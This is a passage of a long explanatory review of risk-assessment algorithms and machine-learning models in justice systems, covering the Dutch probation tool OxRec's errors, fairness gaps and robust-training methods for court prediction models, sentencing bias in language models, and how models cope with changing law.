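This could reverse the main conclusion about the direction of the errors. In the simulation, the errors understated general risk in 75% of combinations. This is probably mostly because three of OxRec's four options for sentence length are six months or more, the group whose risk the swap understated. But in the 2011–2012 sample, only 13% of people had been held that long, while 41% had not been in prison and would have had their risk overstated. If the caseload since 2018 is similar, the swap made about three times as many people appear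 too risky as too safe. Errors in the drug weight and the omission of severe mental illness pushed some estimates the other way, so the overall balance is uncertain. Anyone with access to probation's stored answers could settle this by rerunning the simulation on real cases.

These distinctions were lost in the public discussion. The inspectorate rounded the figure to "approximately a quarter" and applied it to probation's recommendations in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). A member of parliament then asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed any advice,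 because each recommendation rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

Another member asked whether anyone was known to have wrongly received a heavier sentence because of an algorithm's estimate. Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, answered no. That is weak reassurance if nobody can reconstruct the advice, particularly for people outside prison whose scores the swap had raised.

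### The tools for sexual offences

Dutch probation uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R scores ten largely fixed facts, such as age and earlier convictions. STABLE-2007 covers 13 factors that can change over time, such as loneliness and impulsive behaviour, and ACUTE-2007 covers seven that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. In 2023 and 2024, staff used STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year, STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times.

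The inspectors found no mistakes in how the software calculates these three scores, but there is even less evidence that the tools suit the people they are used on. STATIC-99R is based on mostly North American data gathered between 1957 and 2007. A 2014 study tested it on Dutch men who had been in prison or a care institution between 1995 and 2002, and found an AUC of 0.74, which is better than OxRec's Dutch result. However, the researchers did not check calibration, so nobody knows whether its risk categories fit Dutch men. The inspectors found no Dutch validation of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007.

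The risk labels are also confusing. According to STATIC-99R's developers, its "high" category starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while a 20% chance is "low" on OxRec's general scale. The two tools predict different offences, so different cutoffs may be reasonable, but the software doesn't show staff percentages for the three sexual-offence tools. It also doesn't combine their scores, so staff have to do this themselves, starting from the STATIC-99R category and moving it up or down a level if another tool gives a high or low result. Their final judgement matched the tools' result in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec.

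The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security decided that the inspectors' conclusions did not require pausing the other three tools, which remained in use. Distribution shift alone would not easily justify treating them differently from OxRec, whose calibration had at least been checked on more than 15,000 Dutch people. The difference makes more sense given OxRec's programming faults and the inspectors' concerns about discrimination, which they considered a lower risk with the other three.

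### The suspension and the case for bringing OxRec back

The inspectors warned the heads of the three Dutch probation organisations in July 2025. Probation corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the inspection report became public. Van Bruggen said so many staff relied on the tool that probation needed time to agree new ways of working. Correcting the swap but not the six-month rule would have given short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time. The ministry mentions "some adjustments" to the software but names only the swap as repaired. It has promised a full check before OxRec returns.

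The government wants OxRec back because it believes the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent and can guard against errors in reasoning. Officers are supposed to use it as a "mirror" for their own judgement. *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal decision note from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, also gives as a reason that probation wants a tool its officers will not have to defend.

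Those benefits are plausible, but the 2019 validation tested OxRec's predictions, not whether officers give better advice when they see them. Fazel and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of adding a risk tool to routine practice, among psychiatric outpatients. Overall crime was no different where staff used the tool, and violent crime was worse. That tool was a structured questionnaire for professionals, closer to the one Dutch officers now use alone than to OxRec, so the trial doesn't clearly favour working with or without OxRec. The probation service can use the pause to compare officers' judgements with and without OxRec once two years of outcomes are available, although the software faults make the earlier judgements a poor baseline.

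Probation has said it will act on all the inspectors' recommendations, including retraining, but retraining is not in the ministry's more detailed plans. Those plans include an evaluation protocol and an accountability document for each tool, and an investigation of the neighbourhood and income scores. Van Bruggen told parliament that probation would remove these scores only if they cause unjustified discrimination, and agreed that leaving out such facts could make estimates less realistic. Comparing retrained models with and without the scores would show how much removing them affects accuracy.

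OxRec's status at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. In March, Van Bruggen gave no date for its return and promised parliament a progress report in the autumn.

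## Do court text models serve some groups worse, and does robust training help?

Inspectors could check whether each of OxRec's fixed inputs put some people at a disadvantage, but a model that reads the text of a case has no such list to check. It may do worse on files in Italian, or on complaints against certain countries, and finding out requires comparing its scores across groups. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of this kind in *FairLex*. They trained small language models on records from four court systems and tested them on later cases.

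| Court | What the model predicts | Training cases | Test cases | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Which human rights articles a state violated, if any | 9,000 (2001–16) | 1,000 (2017–19) | Defendant state, applicant's gender, applicant's age |
| US Supreme Court | Which of 14 issue areas an opinion concerns | 7,400 (1946–82) | 931 (1991–2016) | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative decision |
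| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Whether the court approves or dismisses a request | 59,700 (2000–14) | 17,400 (2017–20) | Language, legal area, region |
| Chinese criminal courts | Length of the prison term, in six bands | 80,000 (2013–17) | 12,000 (2018) | Defendant's gender, region |

The American task sorts opinions by subject, much as Victor sorts appeals in Brazil. The other three tasks are forms of legal judgment prediction. On all four tasks, Chalkidis and colleagues count a model as fair if its macro-F1 is about the same for every group. For the three prediction tasks, the right answer is whatever the judges decided, so a model that reproduced a biased court's decisions equally well for every group would count as fair.

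### Which gaps held up

In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) trained the same kind of model on the same data. Both teams averaged their results over five training runs. The table shows the two groups' macro-F1 scores after ordinary training, in the order the groups are named.

| Groups | Chalkidis and colleagues | T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury |
|---|---|---|
| Europe: cases against Central and Eastern European states / other states | 70.2 / 48.7 | 50.3 / 43.8 |
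| Europe: male / female applicants | 54.4 / 60.6 | 48.2 / 45.1 |
| Europe: applicants aged 36–65 / 35 or under | 59.7 / 46.2 | 51.0 / 42.9 |
| US: liberal / conservative decisions | 76.2 / 80.8 | 84.3 / 81.8 |
| Switzerland: penal / public law | 83.4 / 56.9 | 82.1 / 56.5 |
| Switzerland: French / Italian | 70.6 / 65.2 | 71.4 / 64.1 |
| China: Beijing / Sichuan | 66.8 / 56.4 | 65.6 / 56.0 |
| China: male / female defendants | 60.3 / 60.1 | 59.1 / 59.6 |

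The Swiss and Chinese results barely changed, but the European gender gap reversed, as did the American gap between liberal and conservative decisions. The European and American test sets are far smaller. If the European test cases resemble the training cases, only about 150 of the 1,000 involve an applicant whom the researchers could identify as a woman. With macro-F1, a handful of rulings on a rarely violated article can shift a group's score by several points. A gap of five or six points on the European data is therefore weak evidence that a model serves either sex worse.

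The gap between defendant states has the same direction in the 2022 paper and the re-run, but its size is uncertain. It is 21.5 points in the paper's table of group scores and 6.5 in the re-run. A second table in the paper, which compares training methods, implies a gap of 16.6 points for the same ordinary training. The paper's text also disagrees with its tables in two places. It reports a European gender gap of 16.2 points, where both tables give 6.2, and it gives two Swiss regions the scores of Beijing and Sichuan. The Swiss regional scores in the table range from 63.9 for federal court cases to 73.6 for eastern Switzerland.

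### Why some groups score lower

Chalkidis and colleagues found that models did worst on the groups with the least training data for only four of the ten attributes they studied. One of the four is language in the Swiss data, where Italian makes up 5% of the training cases and has the lowest score of the three languages. But Swiss public law has the lowest score of the four legal areas even though it has the most training cases, 31% of the total. In the American data, models score higher on cases against facilities, which make up 3% of the training cases, than on cases against people, which make up 34%.

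They also checked whether each group's outcomes had become more or less frequent between the training and test years. They call this "temporal concept drift", but comparing P(y) in the two periods measures label shift. Groups with low scores generally did not have larger shifts. Outcome frequencies in Swiss public law hardly changed, and those for female applicants in Europe changed more than those for male applicants, who had the lower score in that study.

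This does not rule out concept shift. Suppose a court hears two equally common kinds of appeal, and has always allowed one and dismissed the other. If it then starts doing the reverse, half of all appeals still succeed, so the measure stays at zero, but a model trained on the old rulings would get every new case wrong.

The third possible cause is the share of a group's test cases that have the outcome the model predicts worst. In the European data, this share was 7% for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 57% for cases against other states, which plausibly explains much of the gap. The shares differ because the court finds violations by Eastern European states far more often, which is why the researchers grouped the countries this way. They report that this factor also matched the errors for liberal and conservative decisions in America, but their table shows the opposite,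 with conservative decisions having both a larger share of cases with the worst-predicted outcome and the higher score.

The researchers cite the team that built the dataset, who explain that Swiss courts decide penal cases more uniformly than other cases, with fewer outlying judgments, so the outcome is easier to predict from the facts.

The mix of cases might also explain the regional gap, since about 42% of federal court cases concerned public law, compared with 27% of cases from eastern Switzerland. To check this, Chalkidis and colleagues compared the groups within each legal area.

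| Group | Public law | Penal law | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Switzerland | 55.9 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| Federal courts | 54.5 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| French | 57.4 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| Italian | 56.2 | 69.4 | 65.2 |

They concluded that legal area does not account for the gaps, because the same groups lag within each area. But the size of the gaps differs by area. In public law, where the model does poorly for everyone, they are less than two points. In penal law, where the model is supposed to work best, they are 13 or 14 points, and Italian-speaking defendants get worse predictions.

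### Four objectives for robust training

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all N cases, (1/N) Σ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on case i. Chalkidis and colleagues tested four alternatives that use either the average loss in each group g, written L_g, or the group labels.

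**Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** looks for the model that minimises

max over q of Σ q_g L_g,

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a helpful reading: each set of weights is a mix of groups that the model might meet in use, and the method prepares for the worst mix. The worst mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

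In practice the software shifts weight towards that group gradually. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4, their weights after one step are 0.62 and 0.38. If the losses stay the same, the weights after two steps are 0.73 and 0.27.

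**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** minimises

(1/G) Σ (L_g + λP_g),

where G is the number of groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty P_g. To compute the penalty, the software asks how fast a group's loss would change if one multiplied all of the model's raw outputs for that group by a number slightly above or below 1, and squares the answer. A large penalty means that the group would be better off with its own scaling, a sign that the model relies on features that mean different things in different groups.

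**Risk extrapolation (V-REx)** minimises

average loss + λ × Var(L₁, …, L_G).

The variance is zero when every group has the same loss. With losses of 0.9 and 0.4 it is 0.0625.

**Adversarial removal** adds a second classifier that tries to work out a person's group from the main model's internal representation of the text. The main model minimises

average loss − λ × (the second classifier's loss),

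so it gains when the second classifier fails. The aim is a representation that carries no trace of the group. The danger is that traces of the group may also be useful evidence. A Swiss model that cannot tell penal from public law has lost something a lawyer would consider essential.

### What the methods did to the weakest group

The table gives worst-group performance in the 2022 study, again as macro-F1.

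| Groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: defendant state | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Europe: gender | 54.4 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Europe: age | 46.2 | 44.3 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| US: respondent type | 70.8 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 53.1 |
| US: decision direction | 76.6 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 40.3 |
| Switzerland: language | 65.0 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 59.0 |
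| Switzerland: legal area | 56.9 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Switzerland: region | 63.9 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| China: gender | 60.1 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 58.3 | 52.1 |
| China: region | 56.4 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 50.8 |

Group DRO raised the lowest group score for four of the ten attributes and lowered it for six. On average across all ten, it lowered that score by 0.3 points. IRM and V-REx each lowered it by about 0.5 points, and adversarial removal lowered it by 8.8. These results fall far short of the gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO on images and general text.

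Robust training helped most clearly with language groups in the Swiss data. Group DRO raised the lowest score by 4.9 points and the average across the three languages from 67.8 to 70.5, so the weaker group improved without lowering the others' scores overall. When the groups were legal areas, the average fell from 69.4 to 57.5 and the lowest score fell by 4.3 points. The spread between areas narrowed considerably because the better-served areas lost even more.

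One explanation is that extra weight helps groups with too few training cases, such as Italian speakers, but not cases that are hard to predict however many the model trains on. That would fit public law, which already had the most training cases. But it doesn't explain why group DRO lowered the worst regional score from 63.9 to 60.2, since federal-court cases are even rarer than Italian ones. It also doesn't explain why drawing equal numbers of cases from each language, without changing the objective, lowered the worst language score to 61.7.

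Another reason is that group DRO protects only against a change in the mix of groups, while the test sets come from later years, when the cases and rulings within a group may also have changed. Chalkidis and colleagues similarly explain that earlier tests took place in controlled settings, while court data are unbalanced across groups and outcomes, and both keep changing.

These methods should be judged on their average score as well as the gap between groups. In the worst result in the table, adversarial removal halved the disparity between liberal and conservative cases on American decisions, but did so by cutting the average score from 78.1 to 41.0.

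When T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury repeated the experiment, they did not see that collapse, and their scores for the same comparison stayed near 80. They also could not reproduce the most encouraging European result. In 2022 all four methods narrowed the gap between defendant states, but in the re-run all four widened it, from 6.5 points to between 7.2 and 11.9. Only equal sampling narrowed it, by 0.2 points. Group DRO again reduced the disparity between Swiss languages, so that finding has the best support. A court choosing a method in 2022 could not have known that it would work for language but fail for legal area, and the later study does not include a rule for predicting this.

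A different value of λ might improve the results. Chalkidis and colleagues' published code sets λ to 0.5 for all three penalties on the Swiss data, and T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury used 0.5 throughout. With λ at 0.5, V-REx would add 0.03 to the average loss of 0.65 in the example above, which is unlikely to change the model much. A developer could try several values on cases from the years between the training and test periods, and keep the one that gives the best results for the worst-served group.

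Improving the underlying model did more for the weakest groups than any of the robust objectives. The 2022 study included a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Replacing it with a small language model raised worst-group performance for every attribute, by 14 points on average. The score for the weakest Chinese region rose from 25.5 to 56.4.

The text a language model is trained on also affects how well it serves each group. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury compared general models with versions that were further trained on each court's documents before learning the task. In China, the further training raised the score for female defendants from 51.0 to 59.6 and for the lowest-scoring region, Liaoning, from 46.8 to 56.7. But in Switzerland, the two lowest-scoring regional groups, Ticino and the federal courts, each lost about two points.

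### Errors that a confidence score fails to catch

A court can limit the harm from wrong predictions by ignoring any prediction with low confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. This works only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury tested this by pairing each wrong prediction with each right one and measuring how often the wrong one had higher confidence. A rate of 0% is ideal, and 50% is no better than chance.

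In European cases, 10% of pairs were in the wrong order when the case was against a Central or Eastern European state, compared with 28% for other states. In Swiss cases, the figures were 20% for penal law and 33% for public law. In both courts, the group with more errors also had errors that were harder to screen out. A clerk who applied one confidence cutoff to all Swiss cases would remove fewer mistakes in public law than in penal law for each correct prediction lost. Language is an exception, since Italian cases scored lowest but had fewer misordered pairs than French or German cases.

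Robust training made this problem worse in Switzerland and China. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury tried six methods there: the four above, equal sampling, and DeepCORAL, which trains the model to represent different groups' texts in statistically similar ways. Every method increased the average share of misordered pairs for all five Swiss and Chinese attributes, though sometimes only slightly. The European and American results were mixed.

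T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also conclude that models are often overconfident about large, well-represented groups, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a second measure, which tracks how errors build up as a model answers more cases. Its value is 1,887 for Chinese men and 151 for Chinese women, who make up 8% of the training data, and it tends to rise with group size elsewhere too. An average error rate would not rise just because a group is larger, so the figures look like totals, and a larger total does not show that a model is less reliable for that group.

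### Large language models

Large language models can predict rulings without training on one court's records, so they might avoid some of these gaps. *HALF* (2025) tested several, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on the European cases. GPT-4.1 scored highest overall, averaging 60.2 across the two groups of defendant states and 67.3 across men and women.

Defendant state still produced the largest disparities, from 5.6 to 10.6 depending on the model. These figures are standard deviations, as in the 2022 study. With two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation, so it ranged from about 11 to 21 points. The gap between men and women was at most about 5 points. Because the disparity by defendant state appears in such different models, it probably comes more from differences in the cases, such as the larger share of hard outcomes in complaints against Western European states, than from any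 one training method.

These results call for caution because the models often named articles that were not among the permitted answers, and the researchers excluded those predictions, although a judge would have seen them. The European court also publishes its judgments, so the models may have been trained on some of the test cases and their outcomes.

Comparing a model's scores across groups cannot show whether a gap comes from how the model treats a group or from how hard that group's cases are. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, avoided this problem by changing one fact at a time. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered details such as the defendant's wealth or gender, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 attributes. They asked 16 language models to sentence the defendant in each version,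 then compared the answers for versions that differed only in the altered detail.

The design also detects a bias that equal accuracy can hide. In an example from the study, a man and a woman are both sentenced to 150 months, but a model predicts 100 months for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is equally accurate for both, with an error of 50 months each, yet the sentence it predicts for the woman is twice as long.

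With the models set to give their most likely answer, changing a single detail altered the result in more than 15% of judgments on average. Some of that may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently even at this setting. To look for consistent effects, Hu and colleagues estimated how each detail affected the sentence and counted the statistically significant results. So many tests would produce a few by chance, but 14 of the 15 models had more than that could readily explain. Fourteen of the 15 made significantly larger errors for some groups than for others. Wealth affected 10 of the 13 models they could compare, while the victim's age affected only one.

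The biases tended to match those researchers have found in human courts. Where gender mattered, models were generally more lenient towards women, and where household registration mattered, they were harsher on rural defendants. More accurate models were also more biased. This makes sense if models become accurate partly by learning the habits of past judges, and it is a reason not to use agreement with old rulings as the only test. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

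A count of significant effects does not show how many months a bias adds to or removes from a sentence. The models were also inaccurate overall, missing the real sentences by an average of 65 months, usually by being too harsh. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and lacked extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems, although the one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study did not do significantly better.

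The cases also come from one legal system. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to Czech family law, varying the facts of a dispute over shared parenting to see whether gender affects the split a model proposes. Researchers who alter cases this way have to decide which facts the law treats as irrelevant. Hu and colleagues excluded bribery cases when they changed a defendant's occupation, because a public official's job can be part of that offence. The choice is harder in refugee law. *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical* (2025) points out that outcomes there are supposed to vary with the reasoning in each case, and that a statistical disparity need not be unfair.

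### Differences between judges

Swiss penal law may be easy to predict because judges there agree with one another. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studies French rulings on where children should live, a field chosen because judges have room to disagree. French law lets an appeal court place a child with either parent or have the child alternate between them, and it lists factors to consider without ranking them. Zambrano collected 18,937 of these rulings, made between 2007 and 2017, and replaced the judges' names with codes to comply with French privacy law.

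A language model extracted the facts of each case, and standard classifiers then predicted the outcome. Some classifiers were trained on a single judge's rulings, and a general one was trained on rulings from many judges, with 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the general model. Models trained on one judge did badly on other judges' rulings.

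For a parent, this means a change of judge can be a concept shift even if no law has changed. Zambrano takes the results as evidence that rulings depend on who decides. The size of the effect is less certain, because the figure of 92.9 is for the most predictable judges. Mothers won 67% of all the rulings, and a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict whatever the facts.

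Judges in different cities also see different families. Fathers won 26% of the rulings in Caen and 16% in Paris, and the difference could come from the judges, the cases or both. Comparing judges within one court that assigns its cases at random would separate the two effects. The database lacked some rulings, though Zambrano found unbroken sequences for most of the judges.

Some groups can get worse predictions even when the general model has no fault. If a region has only a few family judges and they depart from the national pattern, predictions will be worse for parents there than for parents elsewhere. Group DRO could treat each judge as a group, but it would have no data on a new judge.

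Another option is to give the model the judge's or court's identity. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) describes systems built on large language models that include this information in the prompt when it is available. A lawyer advising a parent on whether to appeal would want a forecast based on it. But if a judge received that forecast as advice, it would reflect the judge's own past habits, including any that the appeal was meant to correct.

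## Can models keep up when the law changes?

A war or a new statute can change rulings across a whole country, not just in one courtroom as a new judge can. FairLex tested its models on later cases than it trained them on, so its scores reflect some of this change. But it used only one training period per court, so a low score could come from outdated training or from later cases that were harder to predict.

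### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

Data from Ukraine make it possible to distinguish these two causes. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, divided 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from the public court register into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The models predicted from the facts of each case whether the court granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three, using the latest tenth of each period as test cases.

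The table gives macro-F1 for two sizes of XLM-R, a general multilingual language model, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training period | Tested on 2008–13 | Tested on 2014–21 | Tested on 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2008–13 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| Smaller, 2014–21 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| Smaller, 2022–26 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| Larger, 2008–13 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| Larger, 2014–21 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
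| Larger, 2022–26 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The smaller pre-war model fell from 67.2 on cases of its own period to 46.9 on wartime cases, and the larger one fell from 68.2 to 41.0. Outdated training explains only part of this, because wartime cases are harder for every model. Even a smaller model trained on wartime cases scores 60.3 on them. So about 7 of the 20 points that the smaller pre-war model lost reflect harder cases, and about 13 reflect old training data. For the larger one, roughly 9 points reflect harder cases and 18 reflect old training data.

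Models trained on wartime cases did well on older cases. Ovcharov argues that this is because new statutes mostly add to the old ones, so recent rulings still contain older law, but old rulings can't contain laws that came later. The smaller wartime model scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, nine points higher than on wartime cases, but that gap overstates the effect because the pre-war cases are easier. The model also slightly outscored the one trained on pre-war cases, which is better evidence for Ovcharov's explanation.

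Training on cases from 2014–2021 instead of the pre-war years raised the larger model's wartime score by ten points, but the smaller model's by only 1.5. Both models still scored well below those trained on wartime cases.

For the smaller pre-war model, F1 fell by 21.8 points on dismissals and 10.4 on partial awards. Ovcharov attributes the loss on dismissals to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, but label shift may also have contributed. Dismissals are 22% of the pre-war cases but a third of the cases in each later period, where the dataset has equal numbers of each outcome. A model trained where dismissals are rarer will tend to predict too few of them. Recalibration could reduce that part of the loss.

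The study's in-period scores also differ by up to about three points between two of its tables. The second table gives the smaller pre-war model 64.4 on its own period instead of 67.2, and the losses by outcome fit the lower figure better. If the score for dismissals fell most, by 21.8 points, and the score for partial awards fell by 10.4, macro-F1 cannot have fallen by more than 18 points. The drop is large with either starting score.

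A simple classifier that counts words beat all the neural models within each period, scoring 86.5 on pre-war cases and 69.3 on wartime ones. The neural models read only the first 512 word fragments of a case, and they split many Ukrainian legal terms into three to five fragments, so they may have missed most of the facts. Ovcharov also attributes the classifier's performance to explicit phrases about the outcome. If such phrases remain in the cases, part of its score comes from finding the outcome stated in the text. In earlier work by Ovcharov, classifiers of this kind lost 27.9 points between the pre-war and wartime periods, so higher accuracy did not make them hold up better over time.

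Other training data did not prevent the decline. Versions of XLM-R with extra training on legal text from many countries lost only 11 or 12 points, but they started from much lower scores and did no better on wartime cases overall. The smaller model scored higher in every period when it was first trained on Swiss rulings, but it still lost 21.3 points from pre-war to wartime cases.

The study gives no results by type of litigant, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell more for tenants than for landlords, for example. It also doesn't isolate the effect of new law, because the war also closed courts, changed procedural deadlines and probably brought different disputes before the judges. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these should matter little in civil and commercial cases.

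### Retraining as new rulings arrive

Ovcharov next retrained models in date order, from pre-war cases through the later periods. The smaller model's score on wartime cases rose from 43.2 to 59.7, and the larger model's from 41.6 to 60.6. Their scores on pre-war cases rose too, by 6.2 and 1.8 points. Retraining in reverse order, from wartime cases back to pre-war ones, lowered the wartime scores by 14.3 and 12.2 points. Ovcharov did only two runs in date order and one in reverse for each model.

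Models trained on wartime cases alone scored 60.3 and 59.1 on those cases, about the same as the models retrained in date order. Training on older cases therefore helped the models maintain their performance on older cases but added little on wartime ones. That may be because the wartime period supplied 120,000 training decisions. A court with only a few hundred rulings under a new law would probably need the older cases more.

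Mixing old and new cases is simpler than retraining in date order. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) compared the two approaches on six tasks. Four involve classifying British or European Union laws by topic, and two involve identifying which human rights articles an applicant invoked or a state violated. The paper first confirmed that recent data is more useful than old data. Models trained on the newer half of the human rights cases scored 52.3 in identifying violations, against 47.7 for the older half. Training on both halves gave 53.3, so the older cases still helped.

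They then updated models every one or two years and tested each update on the next period. The table gives the average macro-F1. "Replay" means mixing some stored older documents into each new round of training. Group DRO uses stretches of time as its groups here.

| Task | All past data mixed | Date order | Date order with replay | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British laws, 18 topics | 79.0 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
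| British laws, 69 topics | 55.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 64.7 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 35.6 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 34.7 |
| Human rights articles violated | 51.4 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 46.0 |
| Human rights articles invoked | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 45.3 |

Training on data in date order alone helped with British laws but hurt performance on the other tasks. Santosh and colleagues attribute the harm to models fitting the latest period too closely. Replaying older data during training corrected this, but on the two court tasks it beat training on all periods mixed together by less than half a point. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, did slightly better than replay on five of the six tasks.

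Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on all six. Santosh and colleagues suggest that robust methods try to remove whatever varies over time, but the model needs to learn from it. On human rights violations, though, the robust methods beat ordinary training when measured by micro-F1, which gives more weight to common articles. They seem to have done better on common articles and worse on rare ones.

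Updating a model at fixed dates can be wasteful when little has changed and too slow when a lot has. *LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) describes a system that adds a new module only when the text itself changes. The system reads European judgments in date order and learns to predict each next word. It tracks perplexity, which rises when the model gives low probability to the words that follow. If perplexity jumps well above its recent level, the system freezes the current module and starts training a copy of it on the new judgments. For each later text, it blends the modules, giving more weight to those trained on similar material.

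On human rights judgments, the new system's average perplexity was 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary continued training and 2.45 for the best form of replay. It matched replay while training less than 1% of the model's weights and storing no old judgments. Santosh and Vuong warn that replay can reinforce precedents that newer rulings have replaced. They tested the system only on GPT-2, a small, old model, partly because it had seen little legal text beforehand. Predicting a judgment's wording is also a weak test of whether a model applies the right law.

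### The first case under a new statute

When an amendment takes effect, models have no rulings under it to train on. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict judgments could follow a changed statute without such rulings. It split each article of law into six parts: the person who acts, the action, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions (such as intent) and the sentence. An amendment can widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Applying these changes to the six parts produced 31 types of amendment.

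Suppose a bribery article covers public officials, and parliament extends it to company managers. A model that predicted no conviction for a manager should now predict one, while its prediction for an official should stay the same. Researchers can check this without a real ruling under the new law, because each test specifies only how the prediction should respond to the change. A model's pass rate is the share of tests in which it gives the expected output.

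Han and colleagues tested five models, covering older neural networks, pretrained language models and large language models. The models did well when the prediction should stay the same but poorly when it should change. The first result means little, since a model whose predictions never changed after an amendment would also pass those tests. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the amendment changed the sentence.

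All the models did better when a case stated the relevant change directly rather than indirectly. In the bribery example, a model might recognise a "company manager" but miss someone who "runs purchasing for a supermarket chain". Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords instead of understanding the rule. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, describes the LawShift failures as models falling back on outdated concepts from their training data, and suggests that such data may lack a full history of how statutes changed.

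### Chatbots and older rules

Models can have trouble with an amendment long after it should have entered their training data. In 2018 India changed its law on specific performance, an order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges had wide discretion over such orders until the amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel tested three chatbots on 60 contract disputes, including ten on this area of law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026).

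| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on specific performance and the 2018 changes | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct on damages and contract terms | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct on all other topics | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Wrong answers overall | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

John and colleagues propose that decades of older judgments outweigh the amendment in the models' training. That is plausible, but ten cases can't establish it. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 93%. Each chatbot also got only one fewer case right on the amended law than on damages and contract terms, so the amended-law questions may just have been harder.

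More worrying, Meta AI gave itself a confidence score of at least 9 out of 10 on all 19 of its wrong answers. The chatbots had instructions to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have encouraged the high scores. One question had no settled answer because India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled and gave itself 10 out of 10.

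Knowing the latest rule is not always enough, because a court may have to apply an older rule to older events. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests models on this with 100 multiple-choice questions about Korean law. Each question describes a case and an earlier or later change in the law, then asks which combination of dates for the act and the trial would lead to the same result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25%.

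| Model and reasoning setting | Old rule applies | New rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5, high | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72% | 82% |

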